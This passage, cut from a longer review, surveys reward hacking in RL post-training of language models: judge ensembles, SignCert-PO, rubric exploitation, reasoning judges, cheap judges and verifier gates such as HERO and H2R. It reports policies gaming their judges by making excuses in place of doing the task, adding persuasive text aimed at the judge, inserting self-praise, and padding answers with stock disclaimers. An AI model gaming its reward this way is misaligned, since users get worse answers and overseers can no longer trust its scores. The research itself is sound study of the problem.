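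In simulations, the two-anchor estimate came within 0.002 of the true value. A test on school mathematics was much less informative because, with 80 pairs of responses, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, far larger than the typical estimate of 0.017. Afrin and Shihab calculate that a useful guarantee would take roughly 100,000 pairs.

### The cost of caution

Good responses can be unusual, and judges often disagree about unusual responses. The cautious rules then discourage the policy from exploring them, as with the third response in the first table. Dropping such responses from training is milder, but Liu and colleagues point out that one judge may correctly detect a safety problem that the other misses, and the rule then removes the response instead of discouraging it.

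When judges disagree on a case, human review may be more suitable than an automatic penalty. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges that checked whether sources supported a text. On the disputed cases, the judges' ranking changed and no single judge reliably matched the final label.

Dai and colleagues object that ensemble and KL penalties also lower the reward for responses the judge evaluates accurately. Their method, BSPO, needs only one reward model, which also learns to predict the next token in its training data. If the policy writes a token that this model considers very unlikely, BSPO assigns the lowest possible value to that step. It does not change the values for familiar text. In Dai and colleagues' tests, BSPO reached the highest gold score with reward models of three sizes. BSPO assumes that the reward model is reliable on familiar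 text, so it does not protect against a bias already present in the preference data.

### Caution with a single reward model

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to best-of-n, subtracting a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from one reward model's score. Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, instead checks how easily a small change in the reward model would reverse the direction of an update.

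A reward model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of internal numbers, h. If A is a response's advantage (without division by the standard deviation) and h̄ is the group's average of h, the smallest change in the weights that could flip the sign of A is:

Δ = |A| / distance between h and h̄

SignCert-PO then replaces the advantage with A · (1 − ε/Δ), where ε sets how cautious the method is. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of +0.3, and ε is 0.1. If the first is at distance 2 from the group's average, Δ is 0.15 and its advantage shrinks to +0.1. If the second is at distance 6, Δ is 0.05 and its advantage becomes −0.3. The method therefore discourages a highly scored response if it is unusual enough, whether or not it is good.

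Ono and colleagues compared the methods by how often the policy's response beat a reference response:

| Policy and task | Before training | No correction | Cautious ensemble | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
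| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings and took almost no extra time. A judge from an unrelated model family ranked the methods in the same order on the Pythia 1B summaries. But much of the large gain there came from avoiding a late collapse. The uncorrected policy had peaked at 55.8% during training, so perfectly timed early stopping would have closed most of the gap. With a very weak KL penalty, quality collapsed under SignCert-PO too, which suggests that it delays exploitation.

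More caution also lowered the win rate. On the Qwen2.5 1.5B summaries, Ono and colleagues raised from 10% to 50% the share of responses whose advantage the method reverses. The reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses rose from 67.1% to 71.7%, but the win rate fell from 66.0% to 53.6%. The policy kept to responses that the reward model scored more reliably and missed better ones elsewhere.

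Like an ensemble, SignCert-PO can miss a consistent bias. If a reward model consistently gives a large bonus for a flourish, responses with that flourish get a large advantage. A small change in the model's weights may not reverse that advantage, so the method can treat the bias as a reliable signal.

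## Does a stronger judge do better than these controls?

The controls described so far adjust a judge's scores or combine them with other judges' scores. A developer could instead replace the judge with a better one, which should make fewer errors for the policy to exploit. In the experiments below, stronger judges greatly reduced exploitation. But they only partly reduced the harm from rubrics that left out something important, and some policies eventually learned to fool even a strong judge.

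### Weak and strong judges with the same rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric. A judge decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. They ran GRPO twice per subject with the same settings, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one.

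A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but never supplied rewards. On the untrained policy's responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both. However, the strong judge did about as well as the panel's members in a comparison with human experts, so the panel is more of a second opinion on that judge than a more reliable standard.

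To measure exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge begins to credit three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3, the exploitation rate is 30%. Because the panel has to be unanimous, the measure probably misses some criteria that the judge credits wrongly.

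| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A large share of the weak judge's credits were wrong from the start because the untrained policy met few criteria. If the policy met about a quarter of them, GPT-4o-mini's error rates imply about 18 correct credits and 10 wrong ones per 100 medical criteria, so more than a third of the judge's credits would have been wrong.

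A policy can still improve when its exploitation rate is high. The panel's reward for the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's own scores kept rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters scored higher with the panel, but their exploitation rates rose just as much.

### How the judges were wrong

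Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to describe why the judge had erred in each of 53,447 wrong credits, and sorted the descriptions into three types. One of their criteria requires a response to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A judge could wrongly credit it in any of these ways:

- **Partial satisfaction (36.0% of cases).** The response states that plasma volume rises more but never mentions dilution.
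- **Inferred content (34.6%).** The response mentions that anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge assumes the explanation.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The response states that blood volume rises in pregnancy, which is a related but different claim.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and at every stage of training.

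### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten responses to each prompt. They then compute how likely the policy would have been to write the same responses without seeing the rubric:

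gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

If the two log-probabilities are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. This is a demanding target because, even before training, the medical policy scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric, about twice the highest score that training with the weak judge achieved without it.

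Within each of the four runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's score peaked at or near the end of the run, so it gave no signal to stop earlier. But stopping at the right time helped little, because most of the harm from the weak judge was a lower peak in the panel's reward. Across three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45–1.81% for stopping at the peak of the weak judge's score.

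The gap also measures quality only by the rubric. In the runs with the strong judge, the gap was still improving at the end of training, even though the policy's answers had by then become worse in ways the rubric did not cover.

### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the untrained medical policy with the final policy from the strong judge's run. When the models graded with the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where it had lost ground:

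| Quality | Untrained | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. A criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" is also pass-or-fail, so once a response has failed it, further errors don't lower the score.

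During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The policy met 60.4% of the criteria that require a safety disclaimer, up from 25.6%, and it could meet them by adding standard advice to see a doctor.

The ratings without a rubric were also slanted, because the panel was instructed to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. Longer answers contain more claims, so they can lose points for correctness even if the share of false claims stays the same. As training went on, responses that met more presence criteria did contain more false claims, but not a larger share of them. No humans compared the answers, and nobody retrained the policy with a more balanced rubric to confirm the cause.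 Still, the panel's clear preference for the shorter answers is notable because LLM evaluators usually favour longer ones.

The rubric's balance seems to matter. On HealthBench, whose physician-written criteria give 22.5% of the weight to absence, the overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02.

A stronger judge reduced this damage too. In medicine, overall quality as scored by one of the panel's models fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65. Medical answers grew to 2.8 times their original length with the strong judge and 4.1 times with the weak one. The length penalty in the earlier HealthBench experiment removed nine-tenths of the added length without replacing the cheap judge.

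*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes these runs as rubric exploitation, in which a policy meets the criteria but violates their intent. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a better judge fixes the judge's errors but not the rubric's. They cite a study in which rubrics written without a reference answer gave a HealthBench score of 32.0, compared with 35.9 for rubrics written with one.

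### Judges that reason before scoring

Writing out its reasoning before giving a score can also make a judge stronger. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that do this with judges that only output a score. The gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the previous experiment. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained small Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce its scores. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate its written reasoning. The researchers then used each judge's scores as rewards to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

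Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended up exploiting it, scoring high with that judge and low with the gold judge. With larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and declined later. Policies exploited the largest judge even with a KL penalty, and giving that judge rubrics written by the gold judge did not help.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But when the researchers read more than 100 responses from one of these policies, they found that it no longer did what users asked. Instead, it made an excuse and added text designed to convince the judge that the response was good. The gold judge still gave these responses high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them.

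The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the evaluator, the policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, while the much more capable o4-mini scored 79.8%. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, but another policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, used a similar trick to score 86.2% on them.

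The judges' agreement with the gold judge on fixed test data (where 100 is perfect) did not predict any of this:

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' final gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, not trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained to imitate it | 85.9 | High |

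The last two judges agree with the gold judge almost equally often, so the difference in results seems to come from imitating the gold judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge benefits from detailed supervision. But the small judge may also have copied the gold judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool one could also fool the other. In that case, the high gold scores come partly from errors the two judges share.

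More reasoning helped within the range tested. Policies exploited judges that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning more severely than judges that wrote about 200, and policies trained with judges that wrote nearly 1,000 got the best gold scores. This takes a lot of compute, because the judge has to reason about every response the policy samples. The researchers used as many GPUs to run the reasoning judges as to train the policies.

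Mahmoud and colleagues' longest run ended at step 475, well before the gold scores in this experiment began to rise sharply. Their low exploitation rates with GPT-OSS-120B therefore don't show that this judge would have resisted exploitation for 1,000 steps. It might have, since they used a small KL penalty and asked the judge for a verdict on each criterion, which may be harder to manipulate than a single overall score.

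### The case for a cheap judge

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, reach a more relaxed conclusion. They screened 52 models as judges and used 12 of them to train Qwen3 policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on HealthBench. They also trained the largest policy on PRBench, a set of legal and financial questions with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 served as gold judges. These are some of the results on HealthBench's hard questions:

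| Training judge | Verdicts matching the gold judges | Score of the 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82% | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81% | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 |
| No training | – | 0.16 |

Across all three subjects, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B came within 0.010 of the best policy on average and captured 95% of the available improvement. Grading cost 98.8% less than with a gold judge. On HealthBench, it cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Choosing the cheapest judge that matched at least 80% of the gold verdicts cut grading costs by 99.7%. The resulting policies had an average gap of 0.027 from the best policy and captured 82% of the improvement.

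A judge's accuracy matters less than one might expect, partly because GRPO cancels any error that raises every score in a group equally. A judge whose errors favour particular responses therefore does more harm than one that makes more errors of this uniform kind.

The paper's subtitle, *LLM Post-training is Robust to Erroneous Rewards*, claims more than its results support. The researchers picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing how its policies scored, and they never trained a policy with a gold judge, so they can't show that an expensive judge would have been no better. The averages also hide some large losses. On HealthBench's mix of hard and ordinary questions, the cheapest-judge rule captured only 46% of the available improvement.

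Training with some judges seriously damaged the policies. With LFM2 24B, the smallest policy's answers shrank to about one token, and its score on the hard questions fell from 0.08 to 0.03. With Qwen3 8B, policies of all three sizes fell below their starting scores, and Plesner and colleagues could not determine why. On PRBench, answers grew almost to the 5,000-token limit, and by the end of training the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of them, depending on the run.

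### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from treating cheap judges as weak ones. GPT-OSS-20B was the cheapest judge in the second study's main comparison, but it agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on 90% of medical criteria, compared with 92% for their strong judge and 83% for GPT-4o-mini. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because Qwen3 Next 80B matched the gold judges much less often and still trained a fairly good policy.

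**Random or systematic errors.** According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors multiply the learning signal by a factor:

J = 1 − (share of unmet criteria credited) − (share of met criteria rejected)

If the untrained policy met a quarter of the medical criteria, J was about 0.59 for the weak judge and 0.81 for the strong one. If the errors were purely random, the policy trained with the weak judge should have learned roughly three-quarters as fast as the one trained with the strong judge and reached the same level later. Instead, its HealthBench score peaked at 0.293, which the other policy had passed by step 200, and then declined. This fits the systematic errors that Egashira and colleagues studied, which can make a policy level off or collapse.

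They also found that the initial error rate doesn't predict which of these will happen. On arithmetic problems, a checker that accepted near misses both above and below the right answer made accuracy level off. A checker that accepted them on only one side made fewer errors, but accuracy collapsed.

Plesner and others found the same contrast in an earlier coding study, which Gupta and Joshi cite. When they randomly flipped the rewards of up to 15% of groups, the best result stayed within 2 points of the result with clean rewards. But when a real 4-billion-parameter judge supplied the rewards, performance levelled off at 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter judge.

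The distinction explains why experiments with random noise are reassuring, but it doesn't fully explain the results of the cheap-judge study. The judges in that study were real models and presumably made systematic errors, but nobody measured which of those errors the policies learned to exploit.

**Training length** explains more. Plesner and colleagues measured their policies at step 99 on HealthBench and step 49 on PRBench. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested their medical policies on HealthBench every 50 steps, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The last column shows the improvement over the untrained score of 0.214 when training with the weak judge, as a share of the improvement with the strong judge.

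| Step | Weak judge | Strong judge | Difference | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.000 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 | 0.012 | 78% |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.010 | 88% |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 | 0.035 | 66% |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 | 0.039 | 62% |

If this experiment had ended at step 100, it too would have suggested that a weak judge does little harm. At that point the difference was about as small as the average gap for Gemma 4 26B, but by step 450 it had more than tripled. The comparison is reasonable because the two studies used similar numbers of prompts per step, although Mahmoud and colleagues sampled twice as many responses to each prompt. CHERRL also suggests that 100 steps can be too few to reveal the problem. Of the six biases that policies exploited there, Wang and colleagues date the onset of only two before step 99.

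The table comes from one run per judge, and nobody has continued the cheap-judge runs to see whether their scores also separate. Even short runs can fail, as the early collapses with LFM2 24B show. Still, a well-chosen cheap judge may make sense for a developer who plans to stop after 100 steps.

**The evaluator** explains less of the conflict over judges, because a HealthBench rubric was enough to reveal the difference between weak and strong judges in the table above. The choice of evaluator could still hide other problems. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures exploitation by how much the gap grows between the training judge's score and that of a stronger judge from another model family. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge shifts that judge's scores by a constant, so it can't change how much the gap grows. But if both judges share a weakness, the policy can learn to exploit it more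 and more. In Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, both scores rose together while the responses became useless.

Plesner and colleagues used three gold judges from different companies, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Two human experts also checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no errors, which is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%.

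The gold judges in the cheap-judge study graded with the same kind of rubric that supplied the rewards, so their scores could not reflect anything the rubric left out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' replication on HealthBench, the trained policy's official score rose from 0.212 to 0.308, but the panel's overall rating of its answers, made without a rubric, fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The cheap-judge study's grading method would have scored the same change as an improvement.

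## How is a judge's reward gated behind a verifiable check?

Policies have learned to fool even strong judges, but persuasive writing can't make a broken program pass its unit tests. Many tasks have one part that a rule can check and another that needs judgement. In a mathematics problem, for example, a verifier can check the final answer but not whether the explanation is clear. With a gate, the verifier's result determines whether a response can earn a high reward, and the judge only ranks responses within the range that result allows.

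A verifier's pass or fail is often too coarse to use alone. A clear solution and a muddled one earn the same reward if their answers match. When every response in a group passes, or every one fails, GRPO's advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A judge's score can separate such responses, but it also introduces the judge's biases into the reward.

### Adding the scores together

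The simplest combination has no gate. With both scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

reward = w · judge's score + (1 − w) · verifier's result

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) combines an LLM judge with a rule-based check at a ratio of 9 to 1. The policy predicts what a computer environment will return, such as the output of a terminal command, so that other AI agents can practise in a simulation. The judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including format and factuality, and the average is multiplied by five to give a score from 5 to 25. The rule-based check, which only some tasks have, gives a score of 0 or 25.

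If that ratio applies within each reward, passing the check adds only 2.5 points. A prediction that fails the check but gets top marks from the judge earns 22.5 points, while one that passes with an average rating of 3 earns 16. In general, if w is the judge's share of the weight, a failing response outranks a passing one when its judge score is higher by more than (1 − w)/w. At 9 to 1, a lead of just over 0.11 on the 0-to-1 scale is enough. If the verifier has at least half the weight, a failing response can't outrank a passing one.

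The policy learned to exploit the judge by inserting self-praise such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. The rule-based check was one of three defences. The team also told the judge to grade predictable content by exact match, and showed it only the text marked as the prediction, without the policy's reasoning. Because the team used all three, it is unclear how much the check contributed.

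*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness in a system whose policy writes its own software tools. A tool that fails the verifier outright can still get 0.4 from the judge, which gives it a reward of 0.2 when the judge's weight is 0.5. GRPO reinforces the broken tool only if 0.2 is above the group's average reward, which is likely on a hard task where most attempts earn nothing. The paper recommends setting the judge's score to zero whenever the verifier rejects the output, or using the score only to break ties between outputs that pass.

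Giving the verifier more weight doesn't completely solve this problem. When every response fails, GRPO cancels the judge's weight, as it does with an additive length penalty, so the judge's scores alone determine which wrong answers GRPO reinforces, even if the judge has only 1% of the weight.

### Four kinds of gate

Let v be 1 if a response passes the check and 0 if it fails, and let q be the judge's score from 0 to 1.

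| Design | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hard gate | v · q |
| Soft gate | q if the response passes, s · q if it fails, with s between 0 and 1 |
| Score bands | between 1 − β and 1 + β if the response passes, between −α and α if it fails; q sets the position within the band |
| Violation gate | 0 if the response damages something protected, otherwise a weighted sum |

Here is one group of four responses under each design, with GRPO advantages in brackets. The soft gate uses s = 0.3, and the bands use α = β = 0.05. For the violation gate, we assume the first response also overwrote a protected file and the weighted sum is 0.7v + 0.3q.

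| Design | Right, well explained (q = 0.9) | Right, plain (q = 0.4) | Wrong, fluent (q = 0.8) | Wrong, clumsy (q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 9 to 1 | 0.91 (+1.25) | 0.46 (−0.39) | 0.72 (+0.55) | 0.18 (−1.41) |
| Weighted sum, 1 to 1 | 0.95 (+1.29) | 0.70 (+0.51) | 0.40 (−0.43) | 0.10 (−1.37) |
| Hard gate | 0.90 (+1.55) | 0.40 (+0.20) | 0 (−0.88) | 0 (−0.88) |
| Soft gate | 0.90 (+1.60) | 0.40 (0) | 0.24 (−0.51) | 0.06 (−1.09) |
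| Score bands | 1.05 (+1.09) | 0.95 (+0.90) | 0.05 (−0.90) | −0.05 (−1.09) |
| Violation gate | 0 (−0.86) | 0.82 (+1.67) | 0.24 (−0.12) | 0.06 (−0.68) |

Only the 9-to-1 sum reinforces the fluent wrong answer and discourages the plain right one. The soft gate ranks them correctly here, but would rank them wrongly if the judge gave the plain answer less than 0.24. A wrong answer can never outrank a right one with a hard gate, or with score bands as long as α + β is below 1. The violation gate protects against damage, not wrong answers, so it acts as an ordinary weighted sum among responses that do no damage.

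A hard gate that multiplies the judge's score by the verifier's result can still discourage right answers. Suppose three of four responses are right, with judge scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, and the wrong one earns 0. The average reward is 0.55, so training discourages the right answer that scored 0.4. Giving every right answer a minimum reward prevents this in most groups. If right answers earn 0.6 + 0.4q, where q is the judge's score, that answer earns 0.76, above the group's new average of 0.67.

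Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, use such a minimum for questions about images:

reward = 0.10 · format + 0.25 · v + 0.75 · v · steps · (1 + 0.15 · consistency)

A correctly formatted right answer earns at least 0.35, and a wrong one at most 0.10. The "steps" term is the share of intermediate results that match a reference solution. Rules check for matches, so no judge's bias enters the reward, but a valid solution that takes another route loses credit. The ablations remove other parts of the method but not the gate. *ReCode* (2025) combines a learned judge with a hard gate, counting the judge's score for the policy's reasoning only if the policy's program works.

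When the check gives a graded result, the gate can open partially. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) uses the factor f · σ(f) for a search agent, where f is an overlap score from 0 to 1 between the agent's answer and the reference. The factor is 0 for no overlap, 0.31 for f = 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect match.

### HERO: a separate band for each verdict

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) developed the score bands in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, as part of a method called HERO. They wanted a reward for mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check by rule, because a verifier can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

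For each prompt, HERO sorts the responses into those that pass and those that fail. It then rescales the reward model's scores separately within each set:

position = (score − lowest score in the set) / (highest − lowest)

reward if the response passes = (1 − β) + 2β · position

reward if it fails = −α + 2α · position

Suppose two failing responses have raw scores of 12 and 3, and two passing ones have 8 and 5. With α = β = 0.05, the failing responses receive rewards of 0.05 and −0.05, and the passing ones receive 1.05 and 0.95. The failing response with a raw score of 12 has the highest score of the four but still receives a far lower reward than either passing response. Tao and colleagues used 0.05 for training on easily checked problems and 0.1 elsewhere.

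HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. If s is the standard deviation of the scores for one prompt and s̄ is its running average over training:

weight = lowest weight + (highest − lowest weight) · σ(k(s − s̄))

The paper gives two ranges for the weights, 0.5 to 2 and 0.4 to 3. A prompt with average variation gets a weight at the middle of the range. The written formula multiplies the reward by the weight, so the weight would cancel when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. It can have an effect only if training skips that division or applies the weight to the advantages, as the paper's term "advantage reweighting" suggests.

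### HERO's results

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base after a short round of supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 of its own correct solutions. They used three training sets of 2,000 problems each: one easy to verify, one hard to verify, and one split evenly between the two types. Four tests had answers that a rule could check. On the two hard-to-verify tests, GPT-4o compared the policy's answer with the reference answer.

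| Training problems | Tests | Reward model alone | Verifier alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to verify | Hard | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Easy | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to verify | Hard | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

The fine-tuned starting model scored 48.2 on the easy-to-verify tests and 47.1 on the hard-to-verify ones. HERO scored highest in every row, but its largest lead on the hard-to-verify tests came after training on problems that were easy to verify. The lead over the verifier alone shrank from 9.2 points to 2.3 when the training problems were hard to verify, because the gate then depends on a check that often rejects right answers.

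A better check also closed much of the gap. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct decided whether each answer was correct, with no reward model, training on easy problems gave a score of 62.5 on the hard tests, 3.8 points below HERO. On a second model, OctoThinker-8B, HERO scored 32.6 on the hard tests, compared with 30.3 for the verifier and 28.7 for the reward model. That lead came entirely from one of the two tests; on the other, HERO scored slightly below both.

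Tao and colleagues also tried naive blending, a weighted sum of the verifier's result and the reward model's score. The next table shows the average score on the easy tests and the score on one hard test, HardVerify-Math, after training on easy problems.

| Reward | Easy tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Verifier alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Sum, verifier weight 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
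| Sum, verifier weight 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Sum, verifier weight 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Bands without prompt weighting | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| Full HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Blending was hardly better than the verifier alone at any weight. The bands without prompt weighting, which are the fairest comparison, beat the best blend by 2.1 and 8.0 points. Part of this difference may come from rescaling rather than from the gate. In other runs with the same reward model, average scores rose above 40. If the blend used raw scores, differences between them could outweigh the verifier's 0 or 1 even when the verifier had 90% of the weight.

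Those other runs also show why a limit on the reward model matters. When training on hard-to-verify problems used the reward model alone, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 40 in 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH500 climbed to about 75% at step 50 and then fell to nearly zero. The 79.6% reported for this kind of training in the main results presumably comes from a checkpoint before the collapse. A later checkpoint would have made HERO's advantage look much larger.

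Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one made little difference. The easy average rose from 62.0 to 62.8, and the HardVerify-Math score fell from 73.2 to 71.4. This is consistent with the bands preventing most of the damage a weaker reward model could do.

Most of HERO's gain came from ranking the failing responses, and a hard gate would have discarded that ranking. When only failing responses had graded rewards, the policy scored 61.4 on the easy tests and 68.4 on the hard one, compared with 59.4 and 62.2 when only passing responses did.

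### H2R: removing the gate

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, compared a hard gate with weaker ones and found that the hard gate worked best. Their mathematics problems have three linked questions, and the third usually asks for a proof. During training, the prompt includes solutions to the first two questions. At test time it doesn't. The reward is:

reward = 0.6 + 0.4 · min(1, p/4) if the proof is correct, otherwise 0

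The process score p measures the quality of the reasoning on a scale from 1 to 5. A right answer receives a reward between 0.7 and 1. The LLM judge o3-mini produces the process score and, in the same call, decides whether the proof is correct by comparing it with a human-written solution. The gate in this experiment is therefore a judge's ruling, not a rule-based check.

Tu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three versions of the reward. The soft gate let a wrong answer earn some reward, and the ungated version added the two scores.

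| Gate | Accuracy | Wrong answers with a process score of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 34.2% |

Tu and colleagues attribute the drop to policies that copy the statement to be proved and pad it with invalid steps. The judge's instructions cap the process score of a wrong answer at 3, so the last column counts wrong answers at that cap. If the ungated sum kept the same weights, a wrong answer could earn at most 0.3, less than half of what the lowest-scoring right answer earned, so fluent wrong answers were not outranking right ones.

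The harm more likely came from groups with no right answer. These runs used only two responses per group, and at that size GRPO gives any difference in reward the same full-sized advantage, whether it is 0.1 between two wrong proofs or 0.7 between a right one and a wrong one. If 40% of the policy's attempts are right, at least 36% of pairs contain two wrong answers. A hard gate gives both answers zero reward, so the pair produces no update. Without the gate, training reinforces whichever wrong proof the judge scores higher for reasoning.

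The evidence is weak, though. The test set has 46 problems, so the hard gate's lead is two problems over the soft gate and three over no gate. Tu and colleagues also tried eight other pairs of values in place of the constants 0.6 and 4 in the hard-gated reward, which gave accuracies from 39.37% to 42.75%. A small change to the constants thus affected accuracy about as much as removing the gate. o3-mini also graded the test answers. Two other judges confirmed the benefit of the added solutions but were not used to compare the gates.

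### VeriGate: a judge only for groups that fail

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the judge in exactly the groups where H2R excludes it. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate uses the verifier alone, as ordinary GRPO does. If every answer is wrong, it switches to a process reward model, a judge that scores each step of the reasoning. If every answer is right, it does nothing. All-wrong groups are common. Before training, the smaller of the two policies tested got no reward on 45.6% of the prompts in the MATH dataset, and one pass of ordinary GRPO lowered this only to 39.9%.

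VeriGate gives each step credit for its own score and for every later one:

credit of step j = sum of the scores from step j to the end

advantage of step j = (credit − average credit in the group) / standard deviation

Suppose one response has two steps and another has four, and the process reward model gives every step 0.5.

| Response | Credits | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 1.0, 0.5 | −0.16, −1.09 |
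| Four steps | 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | +1.72, +0.78, −0.16, −1.09 |

The idea is that an early step deserves credit if it leads to good later ones. But if scores are never negative, a step also earns more when more steps follow it. In the example, training discourages the whole short response and reinforces the first half of the long one, although the judge rated every step the same. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all the credits for a prompt, or multiplying them all by a constant, leaves the advantages unchanged. The proof doesn't cover a habit that raises every step's score by 0.1, because that adds more to the credits of a long response than to those of a short one.

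They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. The averages below weight the six equally.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
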